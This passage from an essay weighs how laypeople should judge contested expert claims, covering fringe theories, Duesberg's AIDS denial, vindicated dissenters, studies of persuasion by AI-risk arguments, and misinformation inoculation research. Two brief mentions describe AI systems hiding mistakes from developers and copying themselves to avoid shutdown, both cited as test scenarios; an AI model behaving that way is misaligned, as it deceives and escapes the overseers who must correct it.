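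Almost no historians agree with Fomenko, and tree rings, radiocarbon and ancient eclipse records all support the conventional dates. He rejects the dating methods, and a layperson can't easily judge that dispute either. But they can see that his theory requires rival institutions to have cooperated in a vast forgery, and that he made his reputation in geometry and topology.

### Supreme Court justices and Shakespeare

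In 1987 three justices of the US Supreme Court heard a mock trial on whether Edward de Vere, the Earl of Oxford, wrote the plays attributed to William Shakespeare. They decided in Shakespeare's favour, but two of them, Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens, later came to doubt that he wrote the plays. In 2009 Stevens told the Wall Street Journal that the case against Shakespeare was beyond a reasonable doubt, and another justice, Antonin Scalia, also favoured Oxford.

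Judges weigh evidence for a living, so one would not expect them to be easily fooled. Stevens asked where Shakespeare's books were, and why no correspondence with his contemporaries survived. The answer matters only as much as such things were likely to survive. Suppose 90% of genuine playwrights of the period left no surviving letters, and a man who merely lent his name to someone else's plays would certainly have left none. The absence of letters is then only 1.1 times as likely if Shakespeare was a front as if he wrote the plays. If only 10% of genuine playwrights left no letters, it is ten times as likely. A judge used to modern cases, where people leave records of nearly everything, could easily assume a figure closer to 10%. Scholars of the period know that hardly any personal papers survive from Christopher Marlowe either, and few people think someone else wrote his plays.

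The scholars also have positive evidence for Shakespeare's authorship, including title pages, official records and the testimony of other writers who knew him. Oxford died in 1604, and they date about ten of the plays after his death. Anyone can look up when Oxford died, but dating a play takes expertise, and Oxford's supporters dispute the dates.

The most useful sign for an outsider is that the doubters contradict each other. Some have argued for Oxford, others for Marlowe or the philosopher Francis Bacon, and each group finds its own evidence overwhelming, but at most one can be right about who wrote the plays. The same discovery made Alexander distrust his judgement of ancient history. However, the contradiction counts more against each rival candidate than against the doubt itself, because people who disagree about who wrote the plays can still be right that Shakespeare didn't.

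### Duesberg and President Mbeki

Peter Duesberg, Grundmann's example of a lone expert, did important early research at Berkeley on genes that cause cancer. From 1987 he argued that HIV is harmless and that AIDS comes from drug use, including use of AZT, the first drug licensed to treat it. Thabo Mbeki, an economist by training who became president of South Africa in 1999, read material by Duesberg and other dissidents. In 2000 he put several of them on an advisory panel alongside mainstream researchers.

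Some of what the dissidents told him was true. AZT could be toxic, AIDS affected different groups in Africa and the United States, and poverty does make people ill. But HIV was the cause of AIDS, and a study of British haemophiliacs that Sarah Darby and colleagues published in *Nature* in 1995 helps show why. Many haemophiliacs had caught HIV from the blood products used to treat them. Among those with severe haemophilia, about 8 in 1,000 of the uninfected died each year, while the rate among the infected had reached 81 in 1,000 by the early 1990s. Duesberg could not blame the difference on recreational drugs, because most of these patients weren't taking them, or on the blood products, because both groups had received them.

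A layperson can easily follow this comparison once somebody describes it. It is harder to know that the comparison exists and to judge a dissident's reply to it. But Mbeki had the proxy that Grundmann recommends, the judgement of Duesberg's colleagues. In 2000, more than 5,000 doctors and scientists signed the Durban Declaration, which described the evidence that HIV causes AIDS as exhaustive and unambiguous.

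Mbeki's government withdrew support from clinics that gave AZT to pregnant women and restricted the use of donated nevirapine, which helps protect newborns from infection. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that more than 330,000 people died between 2000 and 2005 because South Africa did not introduce a feasible treatment programme in time. They based this on what neighbouring countries such as Botswana had achieved, so the figure depends on how fast South Africa could have done the same. No one can say exactly how many of these deaths would have happened if Mbeki had never heard of Duesberg, because his government also worried about cost. If Duesberg's theory caused even a small share of them, this was by far the most harmful of the four cases.

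### Dissenters who were right

In all four cases a layperson would have done better by deferring to specialists, but specialists have also been wrong. In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to the fit between the coasts of Africa and South America and to matching fossils and rocks on either side of the Atlantic. Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea for about fifty years. They correctly objected that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak to move a continent, but he was right that the continents had moved.

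Alfred Wegener's early converts to continental drift included Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist who compared the rocks of Africa and South America, and Arthur Holmes, a British geologist who suggested a better mechanism. Most other geologists accepted the theory in the 1960s, after magnetic surveys showed that the sea floor was spreading.

Most doctors once thought that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the trainee physician Barry Marshall, concluded that the usual cause was a bacterium. Gastroenterologists were sceptical, but Marshall got a better reception at a bacteriologists' conference in 1983 than he had from stomach specialists at home. He then drank a culture of the bacterium, and his stomach became inflamed. By 1994 an expert panel in the United States was recommending antibiotics, and Marshall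 and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

The dissenters on ulcers and continental drift, and their first supporters, were scientists or doctors, often from a field close to the one that resisted them. The same is true of Semmelweis. A layperson who deferred to the experts would have been wrong about ulcers for roughly ten years and about continental drift for fifty. Siding with every persecuted dissenter would have made them right about both, but they would also have believed Velikovsky and Duesberg.

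A more selective policy would be to watch whether a rejected idea is winning over people with relevant training. But some of Velikovsky's supporters had scientific credentials, so it also matters whether their training covers the part of the theory they are judging. Du Toit believed in continental drift because of rocks he had examined himself. An astronomer who admires Velikovsky's mythology, or a historian who admires his astronomy, is judging it as a layperson.

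An idea's resemblance to Velikovsky's is also not enough reason to dismiss it. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists proposed that an object from space had wiped out the dinosaurs. Many palaeontologists doubted it, but later evidence has made the impact itself hard to dispute.

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

These cases don't show that outsiders who trust their own judgement are usually wrong, because a writer could find four embarrassing examples whether outsiders were good judges or poor ones. Suppose educated outsiders have met 1,000 false theories over the past century. They would have accepted ten if they rejected 99% of them, and 500 if they rejected only half.

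People rarely write about the times outsiders got it right. Velikovsky's books may have sold millions of copies, but nobody counted the readers who thought they were silly. Nor does anyone keep track of the patients who turned down a quack, or the investors who found the flaw in a fraudulent prospectus.

A list of vindicated dissenters has the same selection problem. The palaeontologist Gould wrote in *Drawing a gloriously false inference* that the vast majority of new hypotheses in science turn out to be wrong. Wegener is famous because he was an exception, while most people who brought geologists a mistaken theory in 1912 are forgotten. The list may also omit correct theories that specialists dismissed and nobody has yet shown to be right.

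To estimate how often educated outsiders are misled, someone would have to choose a set of disputed claims before anyone knew the answers, record what outsiders thought of each after hearing both sides, and wait. The debate experiments do something like this on a small scale, with answers the researchers already know. The four famous cases are enough to show that intelligence, and even brilliance in one field, does not reliably protect people from false theories in another.

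### Engineers among violent Islamists

Alexander uses terrorists to illustrate what happens to clever people who have never learned to distrust arguments. He probably had in mind a study by the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog, who collected biographies of several hundred members of violent Islamist groups. In their book *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), close to 45% of the members whose degree subject they could identify had studied engineering, a far higher share than among students in general.

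The finding fits Alexander's explanation, but it fits others at least as well. Gambetta and Hertog found hardly any engineers in violent left-wing groups, which had plenty of theory to offer. If engineers were simply too trusting of arguments, those groups should have recruited them easily too. Gambetta and Hertog thought two causes worked together. Many engineers in Muslim countries had ambitious educations and no suitable jobs, and people who like order and clear answers may be drawn both to engineering and to some kinds of extremism. The second cause is close to an idea Alexander mentions in *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, that engineering may teach a black-and-white view of the world.

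Alexander's explanation also assumes that arguments persuaded people to join. Many people join such groups through friends and relatives, and a list of members' degrees can't show who was persuaded by an argument. Researchers would need to test whether engineers are more likely than other graduates to change their minds after hearing a good argument for a false claim. The same essay has a better example, a man who apparently adopted fundamentalist religion because of Pascal's Wager, the argument that belief is a good bet because the possible reward is infinite.

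### How far AI risk resembles these cases

Like Velikovsky's theory, the AI catastrophe argument draws on several fields, had many early supporters who worked outside universities, and has attracted clever people with technical educations. Ashworth admired Velikovsky's mythology, and Sagan's colleague admired his astronomy. Similarly, a computer scientist might be impressed by Carlsmith's reasoning about how governments would respond to a disaster, and a diplomat by his reasoning about how developers train models.

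That suggests laypeople can check a theory by asking what specialists think of the part those specialists know best. Velikovsky's theory fails this check badly, because astronomers rejected his astronomy and the scholars who could read his ancient sources rejected his history. On AI, specialists are divided. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their research on the neural networks behind modern AI. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. LeCun thinks such fears are badly mistaken. No comparable share of leading astronomers ever took Velikovsky's comet seriously, and no comparable share of leading virologists sided with Duesberg.

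This is a good reason not to class the AI catastrophe argument with the fringe theories, but signing that statement doesn't mean endorsing Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that everyone will die. Someone might sign it because they think the risk is 3%. Hinton and Bengio also have far more expertise on premises 1 and 3 of Carlsmith's argument than on premises 4 and 5.

The fringe theories were also mostly about things that had already happened, so specialists could check them against existing evidence. Huber could look for Venus in older texts, and Darby could count deaths among haemophiliacs. Much of the AI catastrophe argument is a forecast, so even if it is wrong, specialists may not be able to show that as clearly.

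These cases don't favour the less alarming side either. Duesberg's theory was reassuring about the virus, and it did so much damage because it gave a president a reason to ignore a correct warning. A layperson who is convinced by a clever case against AI risk should ask the same questions about it, including whether its author is writing about their own field and what others in that field think of it.

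## What happens to people's beliefs when they hear AI risk arguments

Researchers have begun to count how many people are persuaded by arguments about AI catastrophe, which nobody did for Velikovsky's arguments. In most studies, they ask people how likely a catastrophe is, show them an argument, and then ask again.

### One short argument

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four polls of the American public, with about 570 participants in total and 500 in the largest. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says it did not check carefully for errors.

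In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If the people who changed their estimates had moved up or down at random, a gap like the one between 20% and 15% would appear about 7% of the time. So the poll is only weak evidence that the arguments raised people's estimates at all.

One of the eleven arguments was a placebo. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the argument was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates of the risk, as one would hope, but people rated it the third most compelling. That rating is weaker evidence against direct assessment than it looks. If AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, only about 45 read each argument, and perhaps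 16 of those changed their estimate, so the rankings could easily change in a second poll. All eleven arguments also had average ratings between 2 and 3, so the third-place argument may have scored only slightly higher than the ninth. And someone could find it compelling that AI will change music without thinking that this endangers anybody.

In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided result. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose overall. One commenter found it embarrassing, as a human, that a list of counterarguments could reverse the direction of the change, and suggested adding a reply to each counterargument.

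The reversal may be reasonable. Participants' average starting estimate was 24%. Someone who starts that high may assume the case for catastrophe is very strong, and would be right to lower their estimate on learning that there are several objections to it. But participants read the counterarguments last, and people sometimes favour whichever side they heard last. To separate these explanations, AI Impacts would have had to show some participants the counterarguments first.

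The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, even though people who warn about AI use it constantly. The argument was that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Another commenter suggested that people had first given higher numbers than they believed and then drifted towards the 5%. But someone who defers to experts and thought the risk was 24% should also lower their estimate after learning that experts put it at 5%. People may therefore have learned something from the argument even if it didn't frighten them.

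People also gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons marked with ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. With the slider, more people raised their estimate and more people lowered it, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. So some of the changes in such polls are not changes of belief. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to zero, explaining that most people expect good things from AI.

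### Articles and videos

An earlier study found a much bigger effect. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* (2023) reports ten surveys of 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants read a news article or watched a video about the danger of AI, such as a CNN item on Stephen Hawking's warning or a Vox explainer. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% also moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction or added it to the list. Before the study, more than 90% did not name AI when asked for the three most likely causes, so the idea was new to many of them.

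The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks, counted only increases in worry as an effect in its study, grouping people who became less worried with those who didn't change. The study also had no control group. When people are asked the same question again after watching a video called "I Tried To Warn You", they can guess which answer the researchers hope to hear. The study did not check whether the change lasted.

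Noah Wilson ran a smaller pilot study, also to help campaigners. He had 100 Americans, 20 of them his own friends and family, read one of four short texts on catastrophic risks from AI and say how it had affected them. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned. The differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance. The overall share was about four times the share who raised their estimates in AI Impacts' largest poll, but the two studies used different texts and methods. Wilson asked people whether the text had changed their minds, whereas AI Impacts compared two answers. Some of Wilson's participants may have said they were affected out of politeness, especially those who knew him.

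### Other worries, and the will to act

Swoboda and colleagues doubted that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, as a source of present harms such as bias and misinformation, or as a benefit. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout the experiments, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

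This is by far the largest experiment on the subject, and unlike the before-and-after surveys, it compared groups who saw different material. But a headline contains hardly any argument. If headlines alone can raise concern, some of the increase in the other studies may come from the topic and tone, and a bad argument might have had much the same effect.

Concern about AI catastrophe doesn't necessarily lead people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to learn what would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential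 growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

The test didn't measure any of these causes, or whether people believed the messages. Someone can accept that AI might kill everyone and still feel more inclined to sign a petition about their children's chatbots. The method also compares messages with each other, so one of the six themes has to come last even if all of them would motivate people. A low score doesn't indicate whether a message is true.

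The test does matter to a layperson in another way. If campaigners or AI companies try 18 messages and then use the most effective one, being convinced by it is weaker evidence that it is true, as with the best of twenty arguments.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's views changed. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after the event.

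The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. Using the middle of each range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. How much people changed depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

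| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.)

People's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. It rose most among newcomers, by 0.80 points.

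The survey has several limitations. The speaker and his host wrote up the results. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and began with far higher estimates than the American public gave AI Impacts. About half of those present aren't in the matched results. There was no control group, so the survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a room with a speaker who plainly hoped to alarm the audience. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of this, including the social pressure.

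The paper also gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the change in risk estimates. This compares the hypothesis that people tended to raise their estimates with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to raise or lower them. The ratio is therefore strong evidence that hearing the arguments tended to move people's estimates up, but it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. It is also somewhat overstated, because Kestin and Soares chose the rate of upward movement that best fitted the data after seeing the results.

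Experts changed their minds less than newcomers, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the arguments. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the objections, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and might therefore understand human values. If so, the people best able to judge the arguments found them least persuasive. But there were only ten experts, two of whom changed their answer, and they had described themselves as experts. They may also have barely moved because they already knew the arguments. Someone who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't change their mind on hearing it again, whether or not it is sound, so newcomers would move more than experts in either case.

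Oddly, people who had already heard a lot about the arguments gave no higher estimates before the event than people who had heard a little. If hearing the arguments raises people's estimates by 12 points and the effect lasts, the well-informed should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. The effect may fade, or later reading may cancel it. Newcomers may also attend such an event only if they are already unusually worried, which would hide the difference. A second survey a few months later would have helped decide between these explanations.

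Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people were genuinely updating their beliefs, and they are probably right. But in the school experiment, people who read only one side were also more confident than those who read both, so greater confidence doesn't show that an update was a good one. Repeating the evening with a speaker as sceptical as Yann LeCun would be informative. If the newcomers moved down by 12 points and again felt more confident, the two events together would suggest that newcomers move towards the view of whoever is speaking.

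### Do experts worry more once they know the arguments?

Field thinks unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism among AI experts. Of the people he surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23) or that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI (correlation −0.30).

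These relationships are weak. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Knowing the term was almost unrelated to agreeing that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about it. The survey also included AI safety researchers, who tend to be both worried and well read, and most of whom came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. About 90% of the 1,090 people Field emailed did not reply.

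Field also ran an experiment in which he randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts, so that the results wouldn't depend on who chooses to read what. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's vivid warning had about the same effect as the WIRED article.

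Only 87 people continued past the reading, or roughly 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is also a poor substitute for learning a subject. Still, if experts were sceptical mainly because they hadn't heard the arguments, one might expect reading them to have had a larger effect.

### Months of debate

All these studies are limited because people had an hour or less to think. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict the future more accurately, has twice given people much longer.

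In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people spent several months of 2022 forecasting threats to humanity, including AI. The Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The Institute rewarded them for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so everyone had a reason both to persuade and to listen. They exchanged millions of words, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports "minimal convergence", with the widest disagreement about AI. The experts remained much more worried than the superforecasters.

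Scott Alexander was among those who wondered whether the participants had engaged with the arguments properly. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he suggested that many had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time even for a smart person. In 2013 he had defended people who hear a good argument and don't change their minds. His suspicion that the participants were unmoved because they hadn't heard enough of the argument is compatible with that defense, since we can learn little from someone's failure to be persuaded by an argument they don't understand.

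The Institute tested this complaint in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Its participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and others who knew the field well. For eight weeks the two groups read, argued in an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

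The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this slight convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something like an argument, about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and their *average* estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

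### Why they didn't move

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason. In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments for both sides, and its summary of the other side's case closely resembled what that side wrote. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can repeat an argument correctly without grasping why anyone finds it convincing. Eighty hours is also far more than most laypeople will ever spend on the subject.

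Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. The participants proposed about 250 questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 1.2 points.

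A low starting estimate also limits how far people should expect their view to move, because their current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will one day put it at 1%. A sceptic who expects to stay sceptical therefore isn't necessarily being stubborn, although this doesn't justify the 0.1% estimate itself.

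The groups agreed more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would kill much of humanity or make life very bad, compared with 40% for the median concerned participant. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450, so much of their disagreement about this century was about how soon AI would become that powerful.

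The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help anyone predict the future. The sceptics' position is close to epistemic learned helplessness. These skilled forecasters could follow the arguments and repeat them accurately, but still declined to base their judgement on them. Unlike people who stop listening, though, they said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds.

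The study doesn't show that long debate never changes anyone's mind. The Institute chose people who disagreed strongly, and expected many of them to be articulate defenders of their side. People in the middle might have moved further. The study also had only 22 participants, and their forecasts date from the spring of 2023, so they don't reflect later developments in AI. Rosenberg and colleagues later published a peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

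### Why movement is not accuracy

These results are easier to compare in terms of how strong the evidence would have to be to justify each change in belief. By Bayes' rule, dividing a person's odds after hearing the argument by their odds before it gives the likelihood ratio they would have had to assign to what they heard.

| Study | What people heard | Before | After | Implied likelihood ratio |
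|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, largest poll | One short argument | about 24% | about 25% | 1.1 |
| Existential Risk Observatory | One article or video | 13.5% | 20.3% | 1.6 |
| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.3 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics | Eight weeks of debate | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, concerned | Eight weeks of debate | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |

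The figures are rough, because they treat each group as one person and the questions differed. The last two rows use medians and the others use averages. All of the ratios are modest, and people who saw one article or video moved more than sceptics who debated for eight weeks. (The concerned participants' ratio is below one because their estimates fell.)

None of this shows whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. That depends on how close the implied ratio was to the ratio the argument deserved, which no study measured. If articles like those in the Dutch and American surveys would be just as easy to write in a world where AI is safe, the deserved ratio is about 1 and people overreacted. If they would be much harder to write in that world, people may have reacted too little.

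A typical Harvard attendee who went from 50.5% to 56.9% became more accurate only if the evidence supports an estimate above 53.7%, the midpoint. Soares would presumably count the evening as a success, while someone who thinks Carlsmith's original 5% was about right would say it left the audience slightly worse informed. Both could accept every number in the paper and still disagree, because they would need to agree on what the evidence supports before they could agree on whether the change was an improvement.

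Keeping the same view after hearing the arguments isn't a sign of accuracy either. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one commenter argued that if a long argument fails to persuade smart people with a good predictive record, that is an extremely strong signal that the argument isn't good enough. It is some evidence, since a sound argument should persuade at least a few of them. How much depends on how well these people judge arguments about AI, and their record there is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 tournament questions with known answers. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. But across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate,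 and people's accuracy had almost no relationship to how worried they were about AI. These early scores therefore don't show that either group was right to keep its view.

### An experiment that would measure discrimination

Direct assessment depends on laypeople responding to the quality of AI risk arguments. An experiment could test whether they do by varying how good the arguments are. Studies so far have mostly varied whether people heard an argument at all.

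Researchers could start with separate premises instead of the whole case for catastrophe. For each premise, a specialist who is worried about AI and one who isn't would together write a short argument that both accept as sound: its facts are right and support its conclusion to the degree claimed. They would then write a flawed version. For instance, the sound version might be based on several hundred tests, in most of which a system hid its mistakes from its developers. The flawed version might describe the same behaviour but rely on tests in which the developers had told the system to hide its mistakes, with no acknowledgement that this matters. The two versions should be equally long, easy to read and frightening in the outcomes they describe. Researchers shouldn't adjust them until people find them equally convincing, because they want to measure the difference in how convincing they are.

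Some pairs of arguments would have to support a higher risk and others a lower one. Otherwise, people who notice flaws only in alarming arguments would look like good judges. A placebo, such as AI Impacts' argument about music, would show how much people change their answers just because they were asked twice.

Suppose the sound argument for a higher risk raises estimates by 8 points, a flawed version of it by 7 and the placebo by 2. The audience is easily swayed but barely distinguishes sound arguments from flawed ones, since the sound one raises estimates by only 1 point more. If the flawed version instead raises estimates by 3 points, the difference is 5 points, and most of the response depends on the argument's quality. A study that tested only the sound argument would find the same 8-point rise in both cases, so its results can't show which case holds. The Harvard survey and the study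 of articles and videos have roughly this limitation, except that nobody had established that their arguments were sound.

The researchers should then ask everyone again after a month or two. The change in belief might have disappeared. Worse, people might remember the conclusion but forget their doubts about the reasoning, so that the flawed argument ends up changing beliefs as much as the sound one.

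This would be affordable. If individual changes typically vary by about 15 points, detecting a 3-point difference between two groups takes roughly 400 people in each. Five groups (two pairs and a placebo) would need about 2,000 people, a fifth of the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited, plus extra to allow for those who don't return for the follow-up.

The premises that matter most to a layperson would be harder to test. Specialists from both camps could probably agree that an argument misreports an experiment, but not on whether it is right to conclude that governments will fail to contain a dangerous system. For forecasts like that, researchers could use questions that will have answers within a few years, such as those Rosenberg and colleagues collected for 2030, and see whether hearing both sides made people's predictions more accurate. Good performance on those questions would be encouraging,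 though it might not carry over to predictions about a catastrophe decades away.

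## Whether warnings and training protect people from bad arguments

If laypeople judge arguments badly, training might help. Much of the research on this concerns inoculation, also called prebunking. People are shown a weakened form of a misleading argument along with a refutation, so that they resist the argument when they meet it later. The psychologist William McGuire introduced the idea and compared it to vaccination.

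McGuire thought people are easiest to talk out of beliefs they have never had to defend. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), he used four pieces of health advice that nearly all his students accepted, such as seeing a doctor every year and having a yearly chest X-ray. To inoculate students, he first warned them that people sometimes attack the belief. He then mentioned two arguments against it, such as that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities, and refuted them in detail. Some students later read an essay that attacked the belief at full strength. The table shows how strongly students agreed with the advice on a 15-point scale.

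| What students read | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.4 |
| The attack | 9.9 |
| Arguments for the belief, then the attack | 10.5 |
| A refutation, then an attack using the same arguments | 12.2 |
| A refutation, then an attack using new arguments | 10.0 |

The refutation protected students almost completely against the arguments it covered but gave no real protection against new ones, though McGuire cites other studies in which it gave some. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of McGuire's early experiments with 679 students at Dutch universities, who read the attack two to seven days after the inoculation. Agreement fell by 1.4 points among inoculated students and by 2.2 among those who had read nothing beforehand.

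Inoculation can protect false beliefs as well as true ones. McGuire told his students afterwards that he had written the texts as propaganda, without necessarily following the evidence. At least one of his inoculations defended yearly chest X-rays for everyone, which doctors no longer recommend. Reading a refutation of Velikovsky first might have kept the young Scott Alexander from falling for *Ages in Chaos*, but a follower of Velikovsky could have inoculated him against the archaeologists in the same way.

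### Learning to spot techniques

McGuire's method requires someone to anticipate each misleading argument. Inoculation against a technique instead teaches people to recognise a type of bad reasoning wherever it appears, such as the false dilemma, which presents two options as the only ones. A politician uses a false dilemma when claiming that we must either improve schools or deal with street crime.

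The psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden tested this approach with Bad News, a 15-minute online game. Players spread fake news and gain followers with six techniques, including impersonating people, inventing conspiracies and discrediting opponents. In a 2019 study, about 14,000 players rated the same headlines before and after the game, and they rated the false ones as less reliable afterwards.

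Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested 90-second videos about five techniques used in misinformation, including false dilemmas, personal attacks and emotionally manipulative language. In six experiments with 6,464 Americans, people who watched a video were better at recognising the technique in social media posts, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They improved less at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones, by 0.10 to 0.44 standard deviations.

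Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, some viewers saw a headline and had to say which technique it used, if any. Across 22,632 responses, people who had seen a video were right about 5% more often than similar users who had not. At about five cents a view, the videos could reach millions of people cheaply. But every test headline contained a technique, so the test could not have detected whether the videos also led people to see techniques where there were none.

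### More discerning or more suspicious

Suppose that people accept 80% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones before training, and 60% and 40% afterwards. The training looks successful if we count only the unsound arguments, since people now reject more of them, but they also reject more of the sound ones. Given 100 of each, they judge 120 of the 200 correctly both before and after.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, separates these two effects. It assumes that arguments vary in how convincing they seem, and that people accept any argument above some threshold. Raising the threshold changes their response bias. Their discrimination depends on how much more convincing sound arguments seem than unsound ones. A common measure of it is d-prime, the gap between the two averages in standard deviations:

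d′ = z(share of sound arguments accepted) − z(share of unsound arguments accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Before training, d′ is 0.842 − 0.253, or about 0.59. After training, it is 0.253 − (−0.253), or about 0.51. The training has made people more suspicious and, if anything, slightly worse at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. If it had only raised their threshold for accepting an argument, they would have accepted 37% of the unsound arguments instead of 40%.

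Whether more suspicion makes people right more often depends on how many of the arguments they hear are sound. If 900 of every 1,000 are sound, more suspicion lowers the number that people in this example judge correctly from 760 to 600. If only 100 are sound, it raises the number from 440 to 600.

For ordinary news, making people more suspicious probably does harm. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, present 303 results from 67 papers. In 298 of the results, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, so most people can already tell them apart fairly well. In 203, people made more errors by doubting true news than by believing false news. Training that only makes such people more suspicious would lead them to doubt even more true news.

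### The dispute over the games

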